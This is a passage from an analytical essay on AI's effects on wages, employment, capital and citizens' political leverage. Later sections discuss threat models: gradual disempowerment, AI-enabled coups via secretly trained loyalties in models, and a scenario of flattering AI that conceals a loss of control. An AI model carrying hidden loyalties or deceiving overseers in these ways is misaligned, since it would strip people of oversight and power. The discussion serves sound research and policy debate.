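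Suppose, for illustration, that a is 0.6 and b is 0.3. If AI multiplies the workforce by ten and nothing else changes, wages fall by 60%. If capital also grows tenfold, they fall by about 21%. The remaining loss comes from inputs that can't be increased, such as land. A 26% improvement in technology would cancel it.

Barnett thinks technology could stay ahead for many years, because AGI would also speed up research, but he doubts it could do so forever. Productivity growth of just 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once innovation slows, land and energy become the limit, as land was before the Industrial Revolution. Back then, wages couldn't stay below subsistence for long, because workers died and labor became scarce. If AI can replace every worker, wages could instead fall to the energy cost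 of running the AI, which may be less than the cost of feeding a person.

Barnett puts the chance that wages crash below subsistence at about 1 in 3 within 20 years and 2 in 3 within 100. The calculation about 30,000 years doesn't support the 20-year figure. That figure has to rest on his other argument, that computer hardware multiplies much faster than railways and factories, so an economy could gain AI workers faster than anyone could build what they need to work with. That could happen, but he admits that AI might speed up the building as well, so his odds are best read as one informed person's guess.

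### The price of a processor-hour

A simple inequality shows what Smith and Barnett really disagree about. If AI can do a job just as well as a person, no employer has a reason to pay the person more than the AI would cost. Let c be the computing needed to do an hour of her work and r the rental price of that computing. Then her hourly wage w has a ceiling:

w ≤ c × r

Suppose it takes one processor-hour to do an hour of her work, and a processor-hour rents for $2. The most she can earn is $2 an hour. If the rental price halves three times, her wage ceiling falls to $0.25. Better software would have the same effect by reducing c. A minimum wage above the ceiling wouldn't help her, because employers would rent the processor instead.

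Scarce computing raises the ceiling on her pay. If companies' demand for processors raises the price from $2 to $40, she can earn up to $40. In Smith's example, the AI does five times as much as the doctor in an hour, so it needs a fifth of a unit of computing to match an hour of her work. A unit is worth $2,000 in engineering, so her ceiling is $400. Her work is worth only $200, so the ceiling doesn't affect her. But if computing became so plentiful that another unit was worth only $50, her ceiling would be $10.

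So the disagreement is largely about r. Smith is right that it can never fall to zero, because people will always have some other use for a processor. But he seems to overreach when he claims that the cost of using AI for lesser jobs will keep rising without limit. A processor's rental price depends on the least valuable job that still gets one, and that job could be worth very little even while the most valuable jobs are worth a great deal. For the price to keep rising, valuable new uses would have to appear faster than factories can make chips.

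The ceiling also depends on buyers not caring who does the work. Chess fans still watch human champions even though programs play better, and no amount of computing would give them a contest between humans. For these fans, c is effectively infinite, so the ceiling disappears. The same might be true of live music, some kinds of care, and, if people paid for it, a grandmother's company at a football match.

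It is uncertain how much work escapes in this way. In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) suspects it is less than people think. He imagines an AI therapist that matches the world's best, knows the patient perfectly and never gets tired, and asks whether anyone would still insist on a human. He also asks whether parents would refuse superior treatment for a sick child because it lacked a human touch. They surely wouldn't, but medicine is an easy case for him because patients mainly want to get well. His argument is much weaker where people pay for the human effort itself, as in sport.

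### Rising wages before a collapse

Two economic models show how wages might change on the way to full automation. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) divides work into very small tasks and ranks them by how much computing a machine would need to do each one. People can do every task, while machines can do only those below a level of difficulty that rises over time. More of one task is of little use without the rest, so people are valuable as long as some tasks need them.

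Automation then raises wages by making the economy more productive and lowers them by crowding people into fewer tasks. People earn more than the machines that could replace them as long as K/L is greater than Φ/(1 − Φ), where K is the stock of capital, L is the supply of labour and Φ is the share of tasks that machines can do. With ten units of capital for each unit of labour, this holds until machines can do ten-elevenths of all tasks, or about 91%.

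Wages begin to fall before machines can do every task. In one of the paper's illustrations, they rise until machines can do roughly 83% of tasks, then drop by about 85%. Workers in that economy could see their pay rise for decades before the drop and reasonably conclude that automation was good for them.

Korinek and Suh also let people save and invest, which matters because new capital makes labour scarcer. They simulate four scenarios, each starting with a labour share of 66%.

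| Scenario | What machines can do | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| **Business as usual** | 1% of the remaining tasks each year, but never all of them | Rise with output, which grows about 2% a year |
| **Baseline AGI** | Every task within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before the 20 years are over |
| **Aggressive AGI** | Every task within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
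| **Bout of automation** | Many tasks very soon, the rest slowly | Collapse, then recover from about year 9 as capital catches up |

With the paper's parameters, wages fall by about 64% in the collapse. In the baseline AGI scenario, they then stay flat while output grows by 18% a year, so the labour share approaches zero. The fourth scenario offers some hope, but wages take nine years to recover.

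These results depend on details that nobody can measure yet. When Korinek and Suh add a resource in fixed supply, such as minerals, wages peak after about ten years even under business as usual. When they let AI automate research, wages grow again, because better technology makes everyone's work more productive. Wages also keep growing in their model if a government reserves some jobs for people, such as those of priests, judges and lawmakers, and holds back automation generally, but the country eventually gives up almost all the output it could have had. A government might well accept that loss early on, when it is small, and find it much harder to defend later.

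Restrepo looks further ahead and assumes that AGI can do any valuable work with a finite amount of computing, and that the supply of computing grows without limit. He separates bottleneck work, without which growth would stall, from supplementary work, which the economy can do without. His examples of bottleneck work include food, energy, deliveries and defence. His examples of supplementary work include crafts, hospitality, the work of judges and, he suspects, academic economics.

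In his model, AI eventually takes on all the bottleneck work, sometimes alongside people, but some supplementary work may be left entirely to people. People who compete with AI earn the ceiling, c × r, while those who do the remaining supplementary work earn less, because their work stays unautomated only if they do it so cheaply that the computing is better used elsewhere. The price of computing settles at a constant level above zero rather than rising forever as Smith expects. Wages therefore stop growing while the economy keeps growing, and the labour share falls to zero.

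Restrepo illustrates the scale with estimates of computing power. A human brain may perform 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second, or at most about 10²⁸ for everyone alive. Computers might one day perform 10⁵⁴. That could be far away, since he estimates that the world's computers perform about 10²¹ today, tens of thousands of times less than all human brains even on the lowest estimate. But AI may need much less computing than a brain for many jobs, so the labour share could fall long before computers overtake brains.

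Restrepo also finds that workers as a group would earn more than before AGI. If they didn't, some of them could set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to. In Korinek and Suh's model, workers end up much poorer, mostly because the two models start from different economies. Restrepo compares the future with an economy that has no computing, where people need only their own skills to work. Korinek and Suh's workers start with plenty of machinery that raises their pay, and they lose that advantage when the machinery can run without them. A zone without AI would also need tools, land and energy, and would have to outbid AI companies for them. Restrepo acknowledges that his argument fails if other resources are scarce, though he expects AI to expand the supply of many of them. Nearly all real work uses such resources, so his finding is only limited reassurance for workers.

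In both models, wages would no longer track economic growth after full automation. Restrepo expects the transition to be gradual if chips are scarce, with time for people to move between jobs. If chips are plentiful but the software still has to improve, each breakthrough could abruptly cut the pay of everyone whose last remaining task it automated.

### A good wage with no leverage

Wages can be high even as labour's share of income shrinks towards zero. Suppose wages double while output grows a hundredfold. If the labour share starts at 60%, it falls to 1.2%. Workers could buy twice as much as before, and might be the best-paid generation in history.

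Workers would have almost no leverage in Restrepo's model, where human work and computing eventually add to output separately instead of depending on each other. If everyone went on strike, output would fall only by the 1.2% that people produce and receive in wages, about as much as in a mild recession. A general strike today would reduce output by far more than the 60% that workers earn, because most machines, shops and offices can't run without them. Restrepo writes that "we would not be missed" in a world with AGI, whereas the economy would collapse if half of all people stopped working now.

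Work that people value for being human has the same weakness. A pianist might earn a fortune from audiences who insist on a human performer, but if all pianists refused to play, people would still have electricity and food. By Restrepo's definition, growth doesn't depend on supplementary work, however much people enjoy it. Judges may be an exception, although they appear on his list. If the law allows only human judges to send people to prison, they can change outcomes by refusing to do so, even if AI would write better rulings. They would lose that leverage if the law changed.

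Economists' arguments about wages therefore settle less about economic relevance than they seem to. A high wage shows that somebody wants the work, but relevance depends on what happens when the work stops. If Smith is right, people may live well, which is much better than Barnett's forecast.

### What has happened to young workers

Companies have been able to buy AI that writes text and code since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so some effect on employment might already be visible. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) look for one in records from ADP, a US payroll company. They follow the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers each month. They sort occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could help automate.

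They find no general loss of jobs. Employment in the sample grew by about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4% even in the most exposed group. But among workers aged 22 to 25, it fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. The study's headline figure of 19% is the gap between these young workers, because 0.89 of the earlier employment level is 19% less than 1.10. It doesn't mean that 19% of young workers lost their jobs. The gap was 15% in July 2025.

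Several details fit the idea that AI is replacing beginners. Firms mostly hired fewer young people instead of dismissing those they had. Experienced workers in the same occupations showed no comparable gap. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people use AI mainly to do tasks for them, and employment was flat or rising where they use it mainly as a helper. One possible explanation for the difference between young and experienced workers is that AI can supply what a graduate has learned from books but not yet what an experienced colleague has learned on the job.

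Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap. Exposed and less exposed occupations began to diverge before ChatGPT, particularly around the pandemic. The gap shrinks when the researchers account for the education each occupation requires, and it is larger in the ADP records than in national surveys.

Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, propose working from home as a different cause. Managers find it harder to supervise beginners they rarely see, and beginners learn less without colleagues nearby, so a firm with remote staff has reason to hire experienced people. Occupations that suit remote work also tend to be exposed to AI. Rankings of occupations on the two measures have a correlation of 0.77, with software developers near the top of both and electricians near the bottom. A study that looks only at exposure to AI could easily mistake the effect of remote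 work for an effect of AI.

To separate the effects of AI and remote work, Lambert and Schindler analysed 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. Exposure to either one, taken alone, predicted a fall in the share of new hires going to junior workers. An occupation two standard deviations more exposed had a fall of around 5 percentage points by 2025. When they estimated both effects together, the remote work effect remained, but the AI effect shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero. Firms and regions that had actually offered more remote work in 2021 and 2022 also later hired fewer juniors.

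Research on recent graduates supports the same conclusion. According to Fortune (2026), Federal Reserve economists found that remote work could account for up to 64% of the rise in youth unemployment since the pandemic. In March 2026, 5.6% of recent graduates aged 22 to 27 were unemployed, compared with 4.2% of workers generally and 3.1% of degree-holders of all ages. Lambert and Schindler note that the rise among young graduates began before generative AI had spread and was concentrated in jobs that people can do remotely, whether or not those jobs were exposed to AI.

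Remote work probably doesn't explain everything. Brynjolfsson and colleagues still find a gap after accounting for it, and it is hard to see why remote work would mainly hurt beginners in occupations where people let AI do whole tasks. The gap they measure also kept widening into 2026, after Lambert and Schindler's data end. But AI and remote work affect nearly the same occupations, so their effects are very hard to separate, and Lambert and Schindler say they haven't ruled out strong effects from AI. AI probably explains part of the gap, but nobody yet knows how much.

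Surveys of firms don't resolve this. The US Census Bureau asks businesses about their use of AI in its Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which helps track how widely AI has spread. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues say that the standard US surveys either don't collect details such as workers' ages or are too imprecise to follow young people in exposed jobs. Adoption is also a poor measure of replacement, since a firm can use AI to edit emails and still need its workers just as much. Lambert and Schindler cite a Danish study that linked surveys of AI use to official employment records and found little effect on earnings or hours two years after ChatGPT's release.

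### Why the data don't test full substitution

None of this shows what would happen if AI could do everything. According to Brookings, several prominent studies compare employment trends in occupations that are more and less exposed to AI. That works only while some occupations are less exposed. A graduate who can't find work as a programmer may retrain as a nurse, and the studies use nursing as a comparison. If AI could do every job, she would have no occupation to retrain for that AI couldn't also do, and economists would have no comparison group.

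Even in fairly dramatic forecasts for the next few years, workers can still move into jobs that AI can't do. In the most extreme case in Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, GDP is 32% higher by 2030 and wages in cognitive jobs are 11.5% lower than they would have been without AI. But because workers can move, wages in all other jobs grow faster than they would have without AI.

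The healthy overall figures therefore don't refute Barnett, because wages in Korinek and Suh's model can rise until shortly before they collapse. The gap among young workers doesn't confirm his forecast either, since ordinary technologies also hurt some groups while leaving others plenty to do. A better test would be an occupation in which AI can do all the work without supervision and customers don't mind if it does. If pay there began to follow the rental price of computing, that would be evidence for the ceiling. If people kept earning several times what the AI costs, the models would be missing something important.

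### Living on capital

If wages stop mattering, most income will go to the owners of computing and other capital. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *Life after work*, argue that people could become much better off even as their wages collapse, because they also earn income from investments. Their company, Mechanize, works on automating labour, so they have a stake in the argument, but investment gains can be large. If $10,000 grew at 18% a year, the rate of output growth in Korinek and Suh's baseline AGI scenario, it would be worth about $274,000 after twenty years.

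However, the same growth does nothing for people who have no savings. It also leaves everyone's share of the world's capital unchanged, so people with a very small share would still have a very small share. Work is spread much more evenly than capital, since nobody has more than 24 hours a day to sell. Korinek and Suh's model can't capture this problem because it contains a single typical household that owns all the labour and all the capital, so its investments make up for its wages when they collapse. Smith, who is more hopeful about wages, worries that a few owners of AI could become "quadrillionaires" while doctors and hairdressers get a 10% raise.

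Timing makes this worse because most people have to earn wages before they can buy capital. A 23-year-old who can't get a first job also can't start saving, and may have nothing invested when wages fall. If the gap that Brynjolfsson and colleagues measure keeps widening, young people will be the least prepared to live on capital, even though they will spend the most years in an automated economy.

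People who do own capital can use it to replace the income from work more easily than the influence. Suppose the power plant's few former engineers, who could once have cut off a city's electricity by striking, together own 1% of the company. They receive dividends, and their spending still affects what other companies produce. But shareholders vote in proportion to what they own, so the engineers can easily lose every vote.

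People who own capital have more influence when they pool it. A pension fund that holds a third of a plant can influence who sits on the plant's board, and one that holds a majority can decide whether to automate at all. But capital gives influence mainly in large blocks, and most members of a fund leave the voting to its managers. If those managers rely on AI for their decisions, the members have even less influence.

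Ownership also depends more on other people's cooperation than skill did. The engineer's knowledge of the plant was in her head, and nobody could transfer it to someone else by changing an official record. A share is a claim that courts have to enforce and governments can tax or cancel. This isn't a decisive objection, because her skill wasn't secure either, and AI destroyed its value without anyone confiscating it.

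Restrepo suggests that a society could treat computing as a public resource, like land, and share out the income from it. An equal payment to every citizen would provide for people who start with nothing, whether or not they had found a job in time. But the engineer would have no shares to vote or sell. Like the coffee drinker living on state payments, she would depend on a government that no longer needed her.

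## Would obedient AI keep citizens in power?

Suppose governments and companies solved every security problem, so that no intruder could get into an AI system, no agent could get out, and every AI did exactly what its operator told it to do. Obedient AI could still replace the workers, soldiers and officials whose cooperation gives ordinary people influence. For that reason, Kulveit and colleagues would disagree with people who put security first, who would consider most of the danger over. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who co-wrote their paper, argued in an interview with Wilbin in August 2025 that humans in general could lose control even if every AI did as instructed.

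### Whom the AI obeys

Suppose AI has replaced the officers at a benefits department, and a minister wants to cut off claimants in a city that votes against her. Human officers could have refused, worked slowly or called a newspaper. Whether obedient AI would cut off the claimants depends on whose instructions it follows.

| The AI obeys | What happens to the minister's order | What claimants then depend on |
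|---|---|---|
| **Each citizen** | Every claimant's own AI contests it | Whether anyone has to listen, and how good the department's AI is |
| **The office-holder** | The payments stop | The minister's goodwill, the courts and the next election |
| **The institution** | The AI refuses if the department's rules forbid it | Whoever can change the rules |
| **The owner**, such as a contractor | The company decides whether to comply | The company's interests and its contract with the state |

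Claimants do best here if the AI obeys the institution, as long as the law is on their side. But a minister who can't bypass a rule may be able to change it. Human officers can still resist applying a cruel new rule, whereas obedient AI would apply it immediately.

### Everyone, or everyone but a few?

In *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could concentrate power, argues that gradual disempowerment is convincing only if the AI doesn't really do what people want, or if it does what a few people want and the rest lose out.

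He begins by arguing that if nobody earns wages, all income comes from capital, which people own. AI could invest it for them as skilfully as for anyone else. Even if AI systems earned wages, anyone could copy them, so competition would push their pay down to the cost of running them. They would have little left to save, and governments could tax that. Since people would do most of the spending, he expects them to keep their influence over culture too. AI might produce nearly everything they read and watch, but it would have to please them. People who fell for harmful ideas would visibly do badly, so others would copy those who flourished.

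As for the state, Davidson points out that a few countries and companies lead in AI, and that dozens of people run them. He can't see why these people would compete so fiercely that they all lost control, when each could ask a truthful, superhuman adviser where the competition would lead. He guesses that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

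He concedes, however, that only a small fraction of people would own significant capital, and that states would have less reason to serve citizens whose work they didn't need. It makes little difference to the power plant's engineer whether the few dozen people at the top keep their power, because she isn't one of them. The dispute is mostly about those few dozen people, and it matters a great deal for extinction but much less for whether citizens keep their influence.

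Davidson also suggests leaving most of the work until later. A coup or an AI takeover might leave no time to respond, while a gradual loss would become easier to understand as it happened, and people could use powerful AI to help reverse it. This is reasonable advice for a government that expects to stay in charge, but worse for citizens, because they would have to respond by voting, striking and refusing to cooperate, and they would be losing those powers while they waited.

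### Leaders who serve their institutions

Jan Kulveit replied that much depends on what "aligned" means. He had in mind AI that does what its developer wants and handles conflicts between those wants tolerably well, and he thinks gradual disempowerment could happen with such AI. He agrees that the danger goes away if "aligned" means that AI carries out what humanity as a whole would want on reflection, but people who promise obedient AI are not promising that.

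Kulveit also disputed the idea of dozens of people controlling states and large companies. In his view, the person nominally in charge often serves the organisation more than she directs it. A chief executive who stops pursuing growth, for example, may soon lose the job. He therefore expects organisations to build AI that serves the organisation's interests, including its survival, rather than its leader's wishes.

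He thinks that if a government's AI obeys the state in general, officials will end up approving decisions they haven't really made. If it obeys the president instead, he thinks the republic becomes a personal dictatorship, which he expects citizens and the rest of the state to resist.

Davidson asked what would make government AI obey the state rather than its leaders, and why the leaders wouldn't notice and change its goals. A good answer is that people would want the AI to work this way. Many countries have soldiers swear loyalty to a constitution so that no president can use them for a coup, and Scott Alexander wants AI soldiers to be loyal to democracy itself for the same reason. A president who could easily change the goals of the government's AI could also use it to stage a coup. So the obvious protection against one person taking power makes it more likely that the AI will serve an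 institution that nobody fully controls.

Davidson also asked why AI that served the state wouldn't pursue the state's official goals, such as protecting its people. It might well, but a state can protect people well without consulting them, as a good zoo does with its animals. His question is therefore a stronger reply to the fear that citizens would starve than to the fear that they would lose influence.

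### Property and competition

Kulveit next objected that people can live on capital only while a state enforces their property rights. Davidson answered that property already depends completely on the state, so he didn't see what would change. Duvenaud replied that the consequences of losing property would change. Someone who loses her savings today can still earn a wage, but a pensioner who loses her pension may starve. This seems right, because even if the chance of confiscation stayed the same, most people would have nothing to fall back on.

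Duvenaud's other point about capital was weaker. He noted that the law prevented most Americans and Canadians from investing in leading AI companies that were then privately held, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Another participant pointed out that the same laws would bar most AI systems too. The restriction therefore favours the people allowed to invest, which supports Davidson's prediction that a few people would gain power.

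David Krueger, another of the paper's authors, emphasised competition. Leaders may accept a bargain that makes them rich and powerful for a hundred years, after which their AI does as it pleases with everything they own. Others then have to accept similar terms to keep up, even if they care about what happens later. Cooperation could prevent this, but the parties would have to agree on how to divide the benefits, and often no division is obviously fair.

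Two hypothetical rival companies illustrate the disagreement. Both tell their AI to make the company as powerful as possible, but one adds that its directors must stay in charge. If those directors review every decision, their company will lose to its rival, which doesn't wait for human review. But they could let the AI make all the decisions and reserve only the right to choose how the winnings are used. Obedient AI would compete just as hard on those terms, so keeping the directors in charge would put the company at almost no disadvantage.

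That is a strong reply on behalf of the directors, if they have good reason to trust the AI. Checking this takes time, and a company that skips the check gets ahead. Krueger said his main worry was a trade-off of this kind, in which developers know how to make AI safer but lose too much performance by doing so. So, as Davidson says, his worry is more about AI that isn't reliably obedient. The reply also doesn't help employees or customers, since the directors can keep the final say without sharing it.

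Davidson tried to build the strongest case against his own view. He imagined about twenty leading AI companies, spread across several rival blocs, with customers who prefer AI that flatters them. Truthful AI makes the companies look bad, so they stop offering it and convince themselves that nothing is wrong. When people begin to lose control, no AI warns them. Davidson found this scenario more convincing than he had expected but still unlikely, partly because cultures often change as older generations die, and very good medicine might keep people alive. Someone in the discussion pointed out that old people usually lose most of their influence long before they die, as they stop working and lose touch with decision-makers.

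Advisers may also matter less than Davidson assumes. Another respondent asked why political leaders so often appoint bad advisers or ignore good ones when better advice is available. Leaders who dislike hearing the truth from people may not want to hear it from AI either.

### How kings lost their power

Kulveit uses the British monarchy to show how someone can keep formal power after losing real power. The UK tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, descends from bodies that collected customs duties from about the 13th century. Kings once had a large say in setting those duties and could spend the money. The authority still collects taxes in the king's name, but he no longer decides how much to collect or what to spend it on. Kulveit suggests that AI-run organisations might likewise collect income in people's names while giving them little say in how to use it.

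A commenter on *thoughts on gradual disempowerment* objected that British kings did not lose their power quietly. Charles I defied Parliament and was beheaded. James II also defied it and lost his throne to a successor who accepted tighter limits. The American colonies won independence from George III by war, and the French executed Louis XVI. British monarchs gave up their remaining power peacefully only after these events. On this reading, the parallel would be AI seizing some countries by force while others surrendered, which is much closer to the sudden takeover that Nate Soares fears than to gradual disempowerment.

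The same commenter also thought persuasion had played a part. The best writers were mostly commoners, and some of the aristocrats who read them came to believe that aristocrats should have less power. AI might persuade people in the same way. But the court of Louis XVI tolerated Voltaire's politics because hardly anyone else was as witty. If AI makes wit easy to produce, people who want to keep power could have as much of it as their opponents, even with only 1% of the money.

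Another commenter attributed the decline to kings becoming less useful to their nobles. Medieval kings depended heavily on their nobles, who put up with a king because he could settle their disputes without a war. Once kings became powerful enough not to depend on the nobles, the nobles had less reason to want a king.

In Britain, force seems to have decided the main question, whether a king could overrule Parliament. Monarchs then lost much of their remaining power without a fight, and none has refused to approve a bill since 1708. This history supports Kulveit's claim that a formal power can become empty, but it is weak evidence that rulers lose the first and most important part of their power without noticing.

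Kings also lost power to people they needed. Charles I had to recall Parliament because he couldn't pay for a war without it. Unlike Parliament, obedient AI wouldn't demand anything for itself, so citizens would have more to fear from whoever gave it orders.

### A personal AI for everyone

If the problem is that AI obeys other people, one remedy is to give each person an AI that obeys them. The engineer's AI delegate could read new laws, warn her when one threatened her interests, negotiate for her and help her find people who wanted the same things. *Gradual Disempowerment* itself recommends developing such delegates. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, considers them one of the best available measures.

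Kulveit (2025), in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement*, agrees that such representatives would help somewhat but doubts that they would be enough. As an illustration, he supposes that people now hold 60% of the world's ability to pursue goals, and that companies and states hold 20% each. If only individuals had AI representatives, their share would grow. But companies and states will have AI too, and they can pay for far more computing.

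Kulveit thinks this would be worse than today's inequality, in which a large company already has better lawyers than the people who sue it. Suppose the engineer sues the plant's owner over her pension. Today the owner's expensive lawyers are still human, and a good lawyer who believes in her case can sometimes outwit them. If she has a cheap AI and the owner has one that uses a thousand times more computing power on the case, she can't expect to outwit it.

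Organisations also have more to gain from obedient AI than citizens do. A company's employees misunderstand one another and pursue their own careers. AI systems could share everything they know and work towards a single goal, which would remove some of the company's worst weaknesses. But AI representatives loyal to millions of citizens with different wishes would still have to bargain with one another.

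Kulveit admits that nobody has a good theory of what happens when AI systems of unequal ability negotiate. His research group tried to study it experimentally but had to cut the work back to almost nothing for lack of money. How much a weaker representative loses is therefore unknown and may depend on the task. A cheap AI can tell the engineer that a contract is unfair almost as well as an expensive one, but it might do much worse in a negotiation that depends on predicting the other side.

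Somebody would also have to train the representatives honestly and pay to run them for people without incomes. A government that did so could require every representative to put obeying the law ahead of obeying its user. That would seem reasonable, but the government could then change the law.

The most serious limit is that a representative can only help someone make better use of the influence they already have. Even with perfect advice on how to bargain with the plant, the engineer has nothing to bargain with if the plant doesn't need her and no law requires it to listen. Her vote could still give her influence, because millions of voters with good representatives could discover what they agree on and elect a government that acts on it. Representatives would therefore be most useful while elections still decide who governs. Kulveit similarly concludes that people also need something like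 a state that is committed to keeping its citizens powerful. His remaining doubt is about where people's wishes come from, because a perfectly loyal representative will pursue a wish that somebody else's AI has put into its user's head.

### Seizing power and no longer needing people

Davidson worries more about a few people taking power deliberately. His 2025 report on AI-enabled coups, written with Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, starts from the premise that AI could replace the soldiers and officials who might otherwise refuse to take part.

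They describe three ways it could help. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI openly loyal to him. Someone at an AI company could secretly train a loyalty into models the army later bought. Or a small group could keep the most capable AI to itself and use it to plan, hack and persuade better than everyone trying to stop it.

Of these, only the secret loyalty is plainly a security threat under the definition based on authorisation, because someone has altered a system without permission. Engineers could look for it as they look for other hidden flaws. A president who orders government AI to arrest the opposition is authorised to access the system, and better security would make it harder for anyone to interfere with his orders.

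The other route to concentrated power doesn't need a plot. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine named it the "intelligence curse" in 2025, after the "resource curse" that some economists think afflicts countries rich in oil or minerals. They argue that states and companies invest in ordinary people because people bring in taxes and profits, and because they can threaten those in power by voting or rebelling. A government that lives on oil can neglect its schools without losing revenue. If AI did the work, every government and company might have the same reason to neglect people, even if nobody in charge wished them harm.

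As Davidson says, a coup might produce a more extreme concentration of power, but it requires somebody willing to commit a crime and able to get away with it. The intelligence curse requires only that officials spend money where it brings a return. The argument for the curse also depends on the historical claim that states treat people well because they need them.

### War, taxes and the vote

The sociologist Charles Tilly gave the best-known version of that claim in his work on how European states formed. Rulers who wanted to win wars needed soldiers, money and supplies that other people had. Taking these by force was expensive, so rulers often bargained. Though few had intended to share power, they accepted parliaments that could refuse taxes, courts that protected property, and eventually wider political rights.

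He compared European states over about a thousand years and found that they didn't all follow the same path. Where towns and merchants were rich, rulers had to negotiate with them. Russia's rulers used landlords to extract what they needed from peasants, and built a powerful army without granting most people any rights. Serfs were as necessary as merchants but had far less influence, so being needed gave people a chance to bargain only if they could also withhold what the ruler needed.

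Tilly warned that many newer states got weapons and money from foreign powers, so their armies grew strong without the bargaining that had restrained European rulers. AI could give a government similar outside help.

The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that elites extended the vote because they feared revolution. In work published from 2000 onwards, they combine a mathematical model with the histories of countries such as Britain, where Parliament extended the vote in 1832 after serious riots. A frightened elite could promise the poor more money, but it could break that promise once the unrest ended. Giving them the vote was more credible because it was harder to take back.

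The simplest form of their model compares two numbers. Let θ be the share of income that goes to the rich, and μ the share of the economy that a revolution would destroy. The poor now receive 1 − θ, and after a successful revolution they would share 1 − μ, so they gain from revolting if

θ > μ

Suppose the rich receive 50% and a revolution would destroy 30%. The poor could then go from 50% of today's income to 70%. To see what AI might change, add a probability p that the revolution succeeds, and assume that failed rebels end up with nothing. Revolting now pays if

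p × (1 − μ) > 1 − θ

With these numbers, a revolution is worthwhile for the poor only if it has at least a 71% chance of success. If automation raised the rich's share of income to 95%, the poor would have so little to lose that a chance of just over 7% would be enough. Automation by itself therefore makes a revolution more tempting. But if AI guards cut the chance of success to 1%, the rich could prevent a revolution by leaving the poor only 0.7% of all income.

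In an economy a hundred times larger than today's, that 0.7% would be worth more than the half that the poor receive now. They would live comfortably, but their income would depend on a threat of revolt that hardly frightened anyone, and they could expect to receive less each time the guards improved. An income based on such a threat can therefore be generous and still very insecure. This calculation leaves out kindness, law and habit, which also affect how rulers behave.

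The historical evidence has gaps too. The threat of revolution explains Britain's extension of the vote in 1832 better than it explains votes for women, which several countries introduced when nobody expected women to take up arms. Arguments about justice and competition between parties must also have mattered. States may therefore keep serving people for a while after they stop needing those people, but neither Tilly's cases nor Acemoglu and Robinson's include a state that could manage without the help of nearly all its people.

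### Does oil hinder democracy?

Oil-rich states come closer. Political scientists call a country a rentier state if its government gets most of its revenue from sources such as oil and little from taxing its citizens. If states serve their citizens because they need them, rentier states should on average be less democratic.

In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those relying more on oil exports were less democratic, after allowing for differences such as income. The pattern wasn't limited to the Middle East. He found some support for three explanations: governments with oil could keep taxes low and buy support, they could spend more on security forces, and fewer of their people moved into the modern jobs that help workers to organise.

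Comparisons between countries can mislead, however. Saudi Arabia differs from Denmark in many ways besides oil, and its monarchy is older than its oil industry. An authoritarian government might also ruin the rest of the economy and leave oil as the only thing worth exporting, in which case authoritarianism would be causing the dependence on oil. Haber and Menaldo (2008), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, therefore compared each country with its own past. In simplified form, their approach estimates

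Dᵢₜ = αᵢ + β × Oᵢₜ + other factors

where Dᵢₜ is how democratic country *i* is in year *t*, Oᵢₜ is its dependence on oil and minerals, and αᵢ stands for everything about the country that stays the same, such as its geography. Because αᵢ absorbs lasting differences between countries, β shows whether a country becomes less democratic when its own dependence on resources grows. A resource curse would make β negative.

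Haber and Menaldo found no such effect. The published version, *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), criticised earlier studies for covering too few years and not accounting for lasting differences between countries that could distort the results. The paper's own data ran from 1800 to 2006, so Haber and Menaldo could observe many countries before and after the discovery of oil.

Andersen and Ross then went back to the same data and models in *The Big Oil Change*. They conceded that there might have been no curse before the 1970s but found a pronounced one from about 1980. Until the 1970s, foreign companies took much of the profit from oil in developing countries. Governments then gained control of it, and oil wealth became an obstacle to democracy only after that. A study that averages over two centuries could easily miss an effect that appeared in the last quarter-century.

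Researchers who divide their data after seeing earlier results can mistake chance for a pattern. But Andersen and Ross had a good reason to choose the 1970s, since governments can't fund themselves with money that foreign companies take away. The shorter period still leaves less evidence, and it coincides with the years when many countries without much oil became democracies for other reasons.

Researchers also disagree partly because they measure different things. Oil could make a country somewhat less democratic, or less likely to be a democracy at all. A dictator who lets a few newspapers criticise him may raise his country's democracy score without coming any closer to losing an election. Most studies use the score, while Andersen and Ross focused on whether authoritarian countries become democracies.

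The evidence suggests that oil money helps authoritarian rulers stay in power when it reaches the government, though the effect is limited. It doesn't show that rulers with oil always neglect their people. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compare Oman and Equatorial Guinea, two autocracies that each received a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Between 1971 and 2010, deaths of young children fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers with oil spend it on welfare when they fear a revolt. Oman's rulers didn't need their people as taxpayers, but they had to take the possibility of rebellion seriously, and their people got good hospitals.

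### How an AI state would differ from an oil state

In some ways a state funded by AI would be worse for citizens than one funded by oil. Oil money can pay soldiers but can't replace them, so even the richest oil state needs people to guard the palace and run the ministries. Oman's rulers might have had less to fear if they hadn't needed such people. Oil also runs out or loses its value, which is why Saudi Arabia has been trying to build other industries that need skilled citizens. A government living on AI revenue would have no such reason to prepare for needing people again.

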